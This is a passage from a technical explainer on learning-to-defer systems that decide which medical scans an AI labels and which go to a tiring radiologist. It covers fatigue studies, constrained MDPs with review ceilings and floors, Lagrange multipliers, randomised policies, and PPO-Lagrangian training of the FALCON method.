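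A study of 610,104 women in Norway, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also discuss, is less reassuring. Over the first 100 cases, correct recalls fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. The data didn't include the cancers that readers missed, so nobody could calculate what share of all cancers the readers found.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that, as a session goes on, readers in both countries search each image for less time and want stronger evidence before they recall anyone, while their underlying ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue stays the same. In England, this reduced false alarms without a visible loss in cancer detection. In Norway, where readers may have started from a different threshold, it also led them to miss a few cancers.

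Because $w(\rho)$ measures accuracy with a single number, it represents a shift of threshold poorly. Suppose that, late in the day, a radiologist misses 5 more of every 100 diseased scans but raises 2 fewer false alarms on every 100 healthy ones. If 1% of the scans show disease, accuracy rises by 1.9 percentage points. If half of them do, it falls by 1.5. Whether the curve rises or falls therefore depends on the mix of cases, and a system that defers the doubtful scans changes that mix. To model its radiologist properly, a hospital would need one curve for misses, another for false alarms, and a reward that weights the two errors differently.

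Differences in who controls the pace may explain some of the conflict between these studies. Observers could not slow Mackworth's clock, whereas radiologists can look at a mammogram for as long as they like. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which the performance of 22 airport baggage screeners showed little sign of declining over time at low and medium rates of work, but did decline at high rates. They also doubt that tests predict clinical behaviour, since no patient is at risk in a test. For a deferral system, the evidence on pacing suggests that letting radiologists work through a queue at their own pace is safer than requiring an answer every 30 seconds.

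These findings don't rule out that radiologists tire over a long day. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. In the last two hours, 2% of their reports had major errors, compared with 1% earlier on. The review also describes an analysis of 2.9 million examinations in which longer shifts and higher volumes were both associated with more major errors. The doubling in the trainee study is important to patients, but it is an increase of one percentage point, far smaller than the change of 20 to 40 points in the simulated slides.

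### Time of day and number of cases

The counter $\rho$ records only the number of cases, and a radiologist who reads a scan at 11 a.m. may be on the tenth case or the hundredth. A study that compares morning and afternoon readings is therefore weak evidence about how review quality changes with $\rho$.

Time of day and the number of cases already read can even have opposite effects. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022), less experienced radiologists were more likely to ask for further imaging when they read three-dimensional mammograms later in the day. Radiologists with more than five years' experience were not. In England, readers asked for fewer tests as they read more cases. The medical news site MDedge mentions a limitation of the American study that may matter here, which is that the researchers knew the time of day but not how long each radiologist had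 been working.

Timestamps can separate the effect of the number of cases read from the effect of the time of day. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, in *The time course of cancer detection performance*, used the records of a British screening centre to work out when each reader had last taken a break of more than an hour. Across seven readers, the recall rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for the first ten cases after a break than for the next ten. Recall rates showed no common pattern by time of day among the four readers they examined. One recalled fewer women in the afternoon, and another recalled fewer around lunch and at the end of the day. Cowley and Gale likewise found an effect of time spent reading but no significant effect of the time of day. The evidence is thin, but it supports tracking the number of cases read rather than the time of day, at least for experienced readers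 of mammograms.

### Rest and the utilisation ratio

Zhang and colleagues leave out recovery within a shift so that they can study the effect of deferrals in isolation. In the example above, a radiologist who has done 40 reviews therefore has an accuracy of 83%, whether they did them without a pause or spread them over eight hours.

Engineers who design systems for drone operators have a measure that falls during rest. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, use the *utilisation ratio* $u$, roughly the fraction of recent time in which the operator was busy:

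$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{b(t) - u(t)}{\tau}.$$

The term $b(t)$ is 1 while the operator works and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ sets how far back "recent" goes. During work $u$ climbs towards 1, and during a rest of length $\delta$ it shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\delta/\tau}$. Operators react fastest at some intermediate value $u_{\text{opt}}$ and more slowly when they are either very busy or nearly idle. This leads to a simple rule for breaks. When $u$ passes an upper threshold, the operator should rest for

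$$\delta = \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{u}{u_{\text{opt}}}\right).$$

With invented values of 60 minutes for $\tau$, 0.5 for $u_{\text{opt}}$ and 0.8 for the threshold, an operator who starts at the optimum can work for 55 minutes without a pause and should then rest for 28 minutes.

A designer could add $u$ to the state of the CMDP, alongside the scan and the workload. The system could then learn that a deferral after a quiet half-hour reduces review quality less than the fifteenth deferral in a row. But the simulation would have to include the length of each review and the gaps between reviews, which the plain counter does not track.

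The utilisation ratio describes how quickly people respond, but Srivastava and colleagues note that it leaves out fatigue and training. They model fatigue separately, as a reserve of 2,880 units that loses half a unit for every minute awake and refills only during sleep. After 16 hours awake, a sixth of the reserve is gone, regardless of what the person did. If this model were complete, limiting reviews would not reduce fatigue, and the hospital should shorten the shift instead.

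Data on real breaks don't show which model is best. Mou and colleagues describe a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists that measured how closely each draft matched the version approved by senior staff. The match worsened over the day but improved somewhat around midday, with a smaller improvement towards the end of the week. This fits a model with partial recovery. In the English breast screening data, a break of 20 minutes or more also partly reset readers, but towards more false alarms. Their recall rate started at 4.7% after such a break and at 5% after a night off. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend that screening programmes let readers choose their own breaks and avoid interrupting them.

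### Judging the reviewer by recent results

The methods described so far require knowing in advance how the reviewer tires. Mou and colleagues' method, EDA-L2D (Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer), instead tracks the reviewer's performance. A neural network first turns each image into a list of features. A recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases, takes in these features and whether the expert was right on the last case they reviewed. It then computes a score for each label and a score for deferring, and defers if the deferral score is at least as high as all the others. Since only deferred cases reveal anything about the expert, the network keeps using the last known result until the next review.

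The system aims to apply Mozannar and Sontag's case-by-case rule with an expert whose accuracy changes over time. It sets no upper or lower limit on the expert's workload and doesn't plan ahead. In most of the experiments, the expert's accuracy depends on the position in the sequence, so it falls just as much when the AI labels every image. Under that assumption, planning ahead would not help, because giving the expert fewer images now would not improve their accuracy later.

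Mou and colleagues tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, in sequences of 50. The simulated experts were modelled on the accuracy of three real crowd workers, who had each labelled 200 images. They compared the method with an ordinary learning-to-defer system that ignores time.

| Annotator | Pattern of accuracy | Ordinary system | EDA-L2D | EDA-L2D without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
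| 454 | Nearly perfect, then a sharp fall | 90.38% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| 1004 | A brief lapse, then recovery | 91.51% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| 54 | Late decline, then partial recovery | 93.93% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

The gains are about 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. They were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the workers' actual answers, but the smallest was then too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

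The last column shows that the system loses at most 0.36 points without any information about the expert's results, which is surprising for a method built around feedback. During training, it had already learned where in the sequence each worker tends to make mistakes, and a simpler version with a separate deferral rule for each of the 50 positions did about as well. Feedback is more useful when the expert behaves in a new way. When Mou and colleagues lowered annotator 454's accuracy by 15 points for five images, feedback added 0.58 points during the drop.

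It does not always help, however. In another test, the sequences ran for ten images longer than in training, and annotator 54 was 10 points less accurate on those extra images than at the end of the usual curve. EDA-L2D scored 1.58 points lower on them than the ordinary system. The simpler version, which kept using its last rule, stayed slightly ahead of the ordinary system.

A hospital would also have to find out quickly whether its radiologist was right, but for many scans the answer comes days later, if at all. In the experiments, delays reduced the benefit of feedback more than errors in the feedback did. For annotator 454, immediate feedback added 0.36 points, or 0.27 when 30% of it was wrong, while feedback every ten images added 0.15.

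The gains came from tests with experts whose accuracy changed unusually much. Mou and colleagues picked their three experts from the 18 crowd workers, out of 2,571 in the data, who became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. For a test on chest X-rays, they took the daily pattern from the study of trainees' reports and stretched it to span accuracies from 69.5% to 88.5%. Even then the drift was too small to change which cases the system should defer, so they exaggerated it further and called the result a stress test. A hospital whose radiologist's accuracy is fairly steady may gain very little from any of these methods, and it can check its own records for drift before building one.

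### Reasons for a floor

The curve $w(\rho)$ gives little support for a floor of 55 reviews, because the example reviewer has warmed up after five. Accuracy in this model depends only on the number of reviews, so two idle hours would not change a radiologist's accuracy.

The utilisation ratio gives a reason why too few reviews can be a problem, since operators with too little to do react slowly. Srivastava and colleagues also mention boredom but leave it out of their calculations because they know of no tested model of it. The evidence here is about speed, which matters a great deal to someone watching drones and less to a radiologist with no deadline.

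The choice of cases used to reach the floor also matters. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues note that people who search for something rare, such as a weapon in baggage, detect less of it over time. If a hospital reaches its floor by sending the radiologist routine scans, disease becomes rarer among the reviewed scans, which may cause the inattention the floor was meant to prevent. A random sample that includes some scans with known disease would be a better way to reach the floor.

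Too few reviews may also weaken reviewers' skill. Readers in the English breast screening programme must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, or about 20 per working day. This minimum predates any deferral system and is a professional standard, not a measurement of how fast skill fades. However, *Does time of day influence cancer detection and recall rates in mammography?* lists annual volume among the factors that influence how people read mammograms. Because practice builds up over months, a minimum average workload is enough for this purpose, and it doesn't have to be met every day.

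The most direct argument for a floor comes from systems like EDA-L2D. If the radiologist makes several mistakes before lunch and the system stops deferring, it receives no further results and cannot detect that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest occasional deferrals to gather information. A floor on the day's total would force some deferrals, but maybe not at the right time, because the system could assign all 55 reviews in the morning. To keep checking, the hospital would need a smaller floor for each part of the shift, such as three reviews in every 20 scans.

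## What the best policy under a limit looks like

Suppose a shift of 100 scans contains 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard ones in random order, and the system can tell them apart. The radiologist never tires and is right 90% of the time on every kind of scan.

| Kind of scan | Number | AI is right | Radiologist is right | Gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 95% | 90% | −0.05 |
| Medium | 30 | 80% | 90% | 0.10 |
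| Hard | 20 | 60% | 90% | 0.30 |

If the AI labels everything, it gets 47.5 easy, 24 medium and 12 hard scans right on average, or 83.5 in total. Reviews should go first to hard scans and then to medium ones, but not to easy ones, where they do slight harm.

| Limit | Scans to review | Expected correct labels | Price of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0 | None | 83.5 | 0.30 or more |
| Ceiling of 20 | All hard | 89.5 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
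| Ceiling of 35 | All hard, half of medium | 91.0 | 0.10 |
| No limit | All hard and medium | 92.5 | 0 |
| Floor of 60 | All hard and medium, 10 easy | 92.0 | −0.05 |

Reviewing the 20 hard scans adds 0.30 correct labels per scan, which raises the total from 83.5 to 89.5. Reviewing 15 medium scans adds 0.10 per scan and raises it to 91.0, and reviewing the other 15 raises it to 92.5. A minimum of 60 reviews forces ten reviews of easy scans, which lower the total by 0.5. The table still holds for limits on the average number of reviews if the numbers of easy, medium and hard scans vary from shift to shift but average 50, 30 and 20.

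### The price of a review

The prices in the last column come from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns each limit into a charge. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected number of correct labels under a policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ the expected number of reviews. With a multiplier $\lambda_u \ge 0$ for the ceiling and $\lambda_l \ge 0$ for the floor, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda_u, \lambda_l) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda_u\big(J_c(\pi) - d_u\big) - \lambda_l\big(d_l - J_c(\pi)\big).$$

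Collecting the terms that depend on the policy gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda_u, \lambda_l) = J_r(\pi) - (\lambda_u - \lambda_l)\,J_c(\pi) + \lambda_u d_u - \lambda_l d_l.$$

The last two terms don't depend on the policy, so for given multipliers this is the MDP with a fixed penalty of $\nu = \lambda_u - \lambda_l$ per review. If the radiologist never tires, $\nu = 0$ gives the case-by-case rule of Mozannar and Sontag.

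The right multipliers are those that minimize the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. This highest value is never below the best result within the limits, because the terms subtracted for the two limits are zero or negative for any policy that respects both, so subtracting them cannot lower its score. With a ceiling of 35, the highest value is 91.75 at a multiplier of 0.05 and 92.5 at 0.20. It is smallest at 0.10, where it is 91.0 and equals the best result in the table. Altman shows that, under suitable conditions, the minimum also equals the best result within the limits for CMDPs with total costs. For a shift with finitely many scans and kinds of scan, this follows from the duality theorem of linear programming.

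At the optimum, each multiplier also satisfies a condition called *complementary slackness*:

$$\lambda_u\big(J_c(\pi) - d_u\big) = 0, \qquad \lambda_l\big(d_l - J_c(\pi)\big) = 0.$$

A limit can have a positive multiplier only if the policy meets it exactly. For example, the hospital that wants 55 to 65 reviews would get 50 from the best policy without limits. Its floor therefore binds and its ceiling has no effect, so $\lambda_u = 0$, $\lambda_l = 0.05$ and $\lambda_u - \lambda_l = -0.05$. The negative value acts as a reward of 0.05 for each review, just large enough to offset the harm of reviewing an easy scan.

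When the floor is below the ceiling, at most one multiplier is positive, because the policy's workload cannot equal both limits at once. If the limits are equal, only the difference between the multipliers matters. For example, with both limits at 35, multipliers of 0.10 and 0 lead to the same policies as 5.10 and 5.

The multiplier also helps a hospital decide whether to pay for more of the radiologist's time. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) shows how to use the multipliers from one solved problem to bound the best result under other limits. Solving for a ceiling of 35 reviews gives a multiplier of 0.10. The resulting bound for a ceiling of 45 is 92.0 correct labels, which is exact. For a ceiling of 60, the bound is 93.5, but the true figure is 92.5 because only the first 15 extra reviews help. The bound can therefore rule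 out a purchase that isn't worth its cost, but it can't show that a large one is worthwhile.

### A linear program over frequencies

Backward induction, the usual way to solve an MDP, cannot directly handle a limit on an expected total, as Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) point out in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*. Whether to review a medium scan at noon depends on how many reviews the policy requests in every other situation it might meet, including ones that can no longer occur that day. The paper instead uses a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints.

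The unknowns are frequencies. Let $f_t(x, \rho, a)$ be the probability that scan number $t$ is of kind $x$, finds the radiologist at workload $\rho$, and receives action $a$. If scans arrive independently and a share $p(x)$ of them is of kind $x$, the program is

$$\max_{f \ge 0}\ \sum_{t,x,\rho,a} f_t(x,\rho,a)\, r(x,\rho,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a f_{t+1}(x',\rho',a) = p(x') \sum_x \Big[ f_t(x,\rho',\text{AI}) + f_t(x,\rho'-1,\text{review}) \Big],$$

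$$d_l \le \sum_{t,x,\rho} f_t(x,\rho,\text{review}) \le d_u.$$

The shift starts at a workload of zero. The first constraint keeps the frequencies consistent with one another: the radiologist can reach a workload of 12 only by having been there already or by doing a review at 11. The second contains the ceiling and the floor. The policy is then a ratio of frequencies:

$$\pi_t(a \mid x, \rho) = \frac{f_t(x,\rho,a)}{\sum_b f_t(x,\rho,b)}.$$

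For 100 scans of three kinds, the program has 30,300 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can handle. But real scans vary far more, and no computer could handle a separate unknown for every possible image. FALCON therefore learns its policy by trial and error.

The solution also depends on which shifts the hospital averages over. Tercan and Ozay stress that, unlike an ordinary MDP, a CMDP may have no single policy that is best from every starting point. Suppose half of all days are heavy, with 40 hard, 30 medium and 30 easy scans, while the other half keep the usual mix. Hard scans now take an average of 30 reviews a day, and the ceiling is still an average of 35, which leaves five for medium scans. So even though ordinary days have the same mix as before, the radiologist can review at most 10 medium scans on each of them, down from 15.

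### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The multiplier does not always determine the policy, because policies tie when it equals the gain from a review. With a ceiling of 35 and a multiplier of 0.10, the system could review any number of the medium scans without changing the Lagrangian, but it uses the ceiling exactly only if it reviews 15 of them on average. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even on average, but only an equal mix is safe if the opponent can change strategy. Similarly, the solution to a CMDP is the tied policy that would keep the multipliers from changing.

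Flipping a coin for each medium scan gives an average of 35 reviews. Flipping once at the start of each shift to decide whether to review all of that day's medium scans or none gives the same average. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), a paper on sensor networks, proves that a mixture of the second type can be optimal for long-run averages. If only one limit binds, the mixture needs at most two deterministic policies.

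Both methods yield 91.0 correct labels on average, but the radiologist's workload varies much more with one than the other. With a flip per scan, the number of reviews has a standard deviation of 2.7. With a flip per shift, the radiologist does either 20 or 50 reviews each day. A third method, which involves no chance, is for the radiologist to review the first 15 medium scans of the day and leave the other medium scans to the AI. This takes exactly 35 reviews every time, as long as each shift has 20 hard scans. All three meet the average limit, so the hospital has to choose between them, and it should choose the third unless it has some reason to want variety.

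The system rarely needs much randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages with $K$ limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states. The same result holds for a shift because the linear program has an optimal solution at a corner, which has no more positive frequencies than binding constraints. Every reachable state has one consistency constraint and needs at least one positive frequency, so with a single binding limit, at most one state can have two, which means the policy randomises there.

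For example, under a ceiling of 36, the system could review every hard scan of the day and any medium scan among the first 53 scans. This gives 35.9 reviews on average. If the 54th scan is medium, the system reviews it with probability one third, which adds the remaining 0.1. A state that includes the position in the shift can occur only once a day, so the system randomises at most once a day. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* makes a similar point about processes that never end. A policy that randomises in a recurring state may have to do so infinitely often, while a policy that changes over time can keep the number of randomisations within the number of constraints.

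Banning random choices can make the problem much harder. The blog post proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. According to the post, an organisation might still want a ban because random decisions are difficult to explain or reproduce. A hospital can usually avoid the difficulty by adding a simple counter, such as the number of medium scans reviewed so far.

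A different penalty can also break the tie. In Zhang and colleagues' FALCON, the objective penalizes only the amount by which $J_c$ exceeds the ceiling or falls below the floor. With a ceiling of 35 and a multiplier of 0.20, the best policy under the plain Lagrangian would stop after the 20 hard scans, because reviewing a medium scan gains less than 0.20. Under their formula, the first 35 reviews carry no penalty and the penalty for the next would exceed its gain, so the best policy makes 35. Any multiplier above 0.10 gives the same answer. The drawback is that the penalty for a review depends on the policy's expected total, so the system can no longer subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each review.

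### What fatigue adds

Now suppose there is no limit on reviews, but the radiologist is right 95% of the time for the first 20 reviews of a shift and 70% afterwards, on every kind of scan. A fresh radiologist is more accurate than the AI on medium and hard scans, so a rule that ignores fatigue would send all 50 of them for review. The radiologist would get 19 of the first 20 right but only 21 of the other 30. Adding the 47.5 easy scans the AI gets right brings the total to 87.5 correct scans.

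Stopping the same rule after 20 reviews gives 88.1. Because the scans come in random order, the first 20 reviews cover about 12 medium and 8 hard scans, and the radiologist again gets 19 right. The AI labels the other 18 medium and 12 hard scans and gets 14.4 and 7.2 of them right, in total 0.6 more than the tired radiologist would.

Saving the 20 good reviews for the hard scans gives 90.5 correct labels (47.5 easy, 24 medium and 19 hard). That is 2.4 more than before with the same number of reviews, so the gain comes entirely from which scans the radiologist sees. Besides capping reviews at 20, the system has to leave medium scans unreviewed early in the day, even though a review then would still improve their labels.

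For a CMDP with fatigue, the Lagrangian leads to a rule with two charges. Let $e(x,\rho)$ be the radiologist's chance of being right about scan $x$ at workload $\rho$, and $q(x)$ the AI's. The system should review when

$$e(x,\rho) - q(x) \ \ge\ \nu + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[V^{\nu}_{t+1}(x',\rho) - V^{\nu}_{t+1}(x',\rho+1)\big],$$

where $V^{\nu}$ is the best value still achievable when each review costs $\nu$. The second charge is the amount by which one more review now reduces what the system can achieve later. It changes during the shift, while the net price $\nu$ stays the same.

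Suppose the radiologist has one good review left, there is no limit, and each remaining scan has a 50% chance of being easy, a 30% chance of being medium and a 20% chance of being hard. Using the review on a medium scan now gains 0.15. Keeping it is worth 0.095 if one more scan is to come, 0.143 if two are, and 0.166 if three are. The system should therefore send the medium scan for review only if at most two scans remain after it.

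Fatigue also changes the multipliers. Without a limit, the best policy makes 20 reviews, so a ceiling of 35 has no effect and its multiplier is zero. A floor of 30 would force the radiologist to review ten medium scans as well, which would lower the total to 89.5. The subsidy would have to be 0.10 per review, compared with 0.05 for the floor of 60 when the radiologist never tired.

### Rules for cases that do not affect each other

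If reviews don't affect one another, the second charge is zero throughout the shift and only the price remains. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove this for any number of people and AI models. They assume that cases are independent draws from the same distribution and that agent $a$'s chance of being right, $\mu_a(x)$, depends only on the case. Each agent must receive a fixed long-run share of the cases. There are then constants $\lambda_a$ such that the best policy gives each case to

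$$\phi^\star(x) = \arg\max_a\ \big\{\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a\big\}.$$

With one radiologist and one AI, the system sends a scan to the radiologist when the radiologist's advantage is above a threshold. The threshold equals the difference between the two constants. If the radiologist must take exactly 60% of the scans in the first example, the threshold is −0.05, the same as with the floor of 60.

Wu and colleagues assume that cases vary continuously, so the threshold can produce any share exactly. When cases fall into separate kinds, the system may have to break ties at random, as with the medium scans. Ties can occur even among continuously varying images if the radiologist has the same advantage on many of them.

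If the hospital used the threshold to pick the best 35 scans for review, it would expect 91.0 correct labels, compared with 85.8 if it picked 35 at random. Wu and colleagues tested a similar system with image classifiers, language models and human annotators, and it also made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. Their system learned each agent's strengths as it went and used running counts of past assignments in place of the prices.

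In an earlier paper, *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, the group behind FALCON trained a network to follow this kind of rule (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). They require the average probability of using the AI alone to be at least $\varepsilon$, which limits human involvement. They set no minimum for human involvement because they assume that experts usually outperform the AI and that, without this limit, the network would hardly ever use the AI alone. The system can pass a case to one of several experts or combine an expert's answer with the AI's.

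They wanted a constraint because a small change in a fixed penalty often moved coverage to 0% or 100%. Their penalty is the square of the shortfall in coverage, multiplied by a weight $\beta$ that grows during training. A squared penalty leaves a small violation at any finite weight. In the first example, with a target coverage of 0.65 and accuracy as the objective, the remaining shortfall would be $0.05/\beta$, or half a scan per shift when $\beta$ is 10. Across seven test settings, their system's accuracy, averaged over coverage levels, was 0.9 to 7.7 percentage points higher than the best competitor's.

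Banks that check applications for fraud can often wait for a whole batch before assigning cases to experts. The system DeCCaF, from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, uses one model to estimate the chance of fraud and another to estimate each expert's chance of being right. Training the second model requires only one expert's decision on each past case. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once, giving each expert either exactly a set number of cases or at most that number. The bank can change these numbers every day without retraining the models, for instance when someone is on holiday.

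In simulated fraud reviews with teams of nine artificial analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It uses a general-purpose solver, which according to its paper can take very long to solve such problems exactly. If the only limits are on each expert's workload, however, the assignment is a transportation problem, a standard type of linear program that computers solve quickly and whose corner solutions are always whole numbers. The general-purpose solver is necessary only for more complicated rules, such as keeping related cases with the same analyst.

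A budget can also apply to training instead of use. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) limits how often the algorithm consults experts while it learns when to defer to each one. The method asks at most one expert about each training example, and it matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. The trained system could still send every case to the same person. For limits in use, DeSalvo and colleagues cite Reid and colleagues (2024), who treat deferral to one expert as a series of choices under a fixed budget but don't model fatigue either.

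### When a CMDP is necessary

Two questions determine which method a hospital needs: whether a review changes the quality of later ones, and what kind of limit applies.

| A review affects later ones | Limit | Sufficient method |
|---|---|---|
| No | On the average | One fixed threshold |
| No | In every shift, with all scans available at once | Ranking, or an assignment solver for several experts |
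| No | In every shift, with scans arriving one by one | An MDP whose state includes the reviews left |
| Yes | None | An MDP whose state includes the workload |
| Yes | On the average | A CMDP |

Zhang and colleagues argue that fatigue requires a CMDP because each deferral changes the radiologist's future state. But fatigue alone requires only an MDP, and the problem becomes a CMDP because of the limit on the expected total workload. If the ceiling must instead hold in every shift, an MDP is enough even with fatigue, because the state already contains the workload.

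Even where planning is optimal in theory, a fixed threshold may do almost as well. In the fatigue example, reviewing only hard scans achieves 90.5 without any planning. Because the radiologist's accuracy there depends only on the number of reviews already done, the order in which a given set of scans is reviewed doesn't affect the expected total. The simulation used to train FALCON has the same property.

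Looking ahead can still help when the number of hard scans is uncertain. If each scan has a 20% chance of being hard, the number per shift has a standard deviation of 4. On days with fewer than 20, the rule of reviewing only hard scans leaves some good reviews unused. Each would have added 0.15 correct labels if used on a medium scan. Across all shifts, an average of 1.6 reviews go unused, so even knowing the whole day's scans in advance would add only 0.24 correct labels per shift. Switching from the rule that ignores fatigue to the one that reviews only hard scans added 3.0, and a hospital could find the better rule by simulating a few thresholds.

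The gap widens when days differ more. If half of all shifts had 10 hard scans and the other half had 30, reviewing only hard scans would leave ten useful reviews unused on every light day and lose 1.5 correct labels. A policy that depends on the workload and the time could recover part of that loss, because a low count by the middle of the shift suggests a light day.

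## Training with separate estimates of future reward and future reviews

Zhang and colleagues train FALCON's neural network over many simulated shifts to learn when to defer. They use PPO-Lagrangian, a method from Ray and colleagues' work on safe exploration. PPO-Lagrangian combines a standard training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with multipliers that rise or fall until the limits hold.

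### An actor and two critics

The simplest way to learn from a simulated shift is to compare its number of correct labels with the policy's average. If a policy typically gets 90 of 100 labels right and one shift ends with 93, the algorithm can make every choice from that shift slightly more likely. This works eventually, because good choices turn up more often in good shifts, but it is slow. The number of correct labels varies between shifts with a standard deviation of about 3, while one well-chosen review might add 0.07 correct labels on average. The algorithm would need more than 1,800 shifts to reduce the noise in the average to the size of that effect.

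Actor-critic methods judge each choice separately. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* is a learned estimate of the value function, which predicts from the current state how many correct labels the rest of the shift will bring. With it, the algorithm can estimate an action's *advantage*, the difference between the expected total after that action and the policy's average in the same state:

$$A_r(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s).$$

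To respect a limit on reviews, the algorithm also needs a cost critic $V_c$, which predicts the number of reviews still to come, and a cost advantage $A_c = Q_c - V_c$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that the two advantages have the same form but opposite meanings. Training should make an action with a positive reward advantage more likely, and one with a positive cost advantage less likely. (A floor reverses the second part.)

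If the policy ignored the workload, calculating the cost advantage would not require a critic. Suppose the policy sends scans like the current one to review 10% of the time. A review has a cost of 1 and the average cost is 0.1, so the cost advantage of a review is 0.9. Letting the AI label the scan has a cost advantage of −0.1. The critic is useful when the policy takes the workload into account, as FALCON's does. If a review now leads to 0.3 fewer reviews later, it adds only 0.7 to the day's total, and its cost advantage is 0.63.

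In FALCON, one network outputs the probability of each action, the expected future reward and the expected future cost. It extracts features from the image, combines them with the workload, and passes both through four layers that carry a summary of earlier scans. Three small output networks then produce one output each. Zhang and colleagues include the memory layers to track the reviewer's mental state. The layers may also help because the state contains the scan and the workload but not the number of scans left. Both the expected reward and the expected cost depend on that number, and a network with memory can count the scans it has already processed.

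### One round of training

Each round of FALCON's training has six steps:

1. The current policy works through a set of simulated shifts, choosing each action at random according to its own probabilities. Every shift has new images and a new fatigue curve.
2. The algorithm compares the share of scans reviewed with the ceiling and the floor, and adjusts the two multipliers.
3. For every scan, it adds up the correct labels and the reviews from that point to the end of the shift.
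4. It uses these records and the critics' predictions to compute a reward advantage and a cost advantage for each action.
5. It changes the policy to favour actions with a high combined advantage.
6. It refits both critics to the totals from step 3.

Steps 5 and 6 go through all the data four times in small batches. The algorithm then discards the shifts and collects new ones, because the policy has changed since it collected the old ones.

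The critics learn by squared error. If $\hat c_t$ is the number of reviews from scan $t$ onwards, the cost critic minimises the average of

$$\big(V_c(s_t) - \hat c_t\big)^2,$$

and the reward critic does the same with correct labels. The best prediction under squared error is the mean. If similar states led to 36, 38 and 43 further reviews, the critic should predict 39. This suits an average limit, but the prediction contains no information about how far a single shift might stray from it.

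Suppose the system is handling a scan with 59 more to follow. Before it decides whether to send the scan to review, the critics predict 50.00 correct labels and 38.0 reviews from this scan onward. The system sends the scan to review, and the predictions for the remaining 59 scans are 49.16 and 37.9. If the radiologist's label is correct, the estimated reward advantage is $1 + 49.16 - 50.00 = 0.16$, and if it is wrong, the estimate is −0.84. For a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, the average is 0.06. The estimated cost advantage is $1 + 37.9 - 38.0 = 0.9$ in both cases. The cost estimate is less noisy because the system decides whether a review takes place, while the reward also depends on whether the label is right.

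FALCON's estimate combines the surprise at the current scan with those at later scans, weighting each scan at least 5% less than the one before. The estimate therefore depends mostly on what happened over the next 20 or so scans, and it uses the critics' predictions for the rest of the shift.

The algorithm must now combine the two advantages. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which turns logical rules into costs, gives the usual formula: multiply each cost advantage by its multiplier and subtract it from the reward advantage. With a ceiling and a floor on reviews, this becomes

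$$A = A_r - (\lambda_u - \lambda_l)\,A_c.$$

For the review above, with a reward advantage of 0.06 and a cost advantage of 0.9, the result depends on which limit is binding:

| Multipliers | Combined advantage | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_u = 0$, $\lambda_l = 0$ | 0.06 | More likely |
| $\lambda_u = 0.10$, $\lambda_l = 0$ | 0.06 − 0.09 = −0.03 | Less likely |
| $\lambda_u = 0$, $\lambda_l = 0.05$ | 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105 | More likely, by more |

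This agrees with the rule for the best policy, which is to review a scan only if the gain exceeds the net price. The current policy reviews such scans 10% of the time, so the reward advantage of 0.06 is 90% of the full gain from reviewing the scan instead of letting the AI label it. The full gain is therefore about 0.067, which is less than the price of 0.10.

The change to the policy has to be small, because the advantages describe the old policy. PPO achieves this with a *clipped objective*. Let $z$ be the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one. The algorithm maximises the average of

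$$\min\big(zA,\ \mathrm{clip}(z,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any $z$ outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. FALCON sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2. With a combined advantage of −0.03, the objective improves as the probability of review falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and then stops improving. With 0.105, it improves until the probability reaches 0.12. Clipping removes the incentive for a larger change but does not forbid one, since updates for other scans can still move the same probability.

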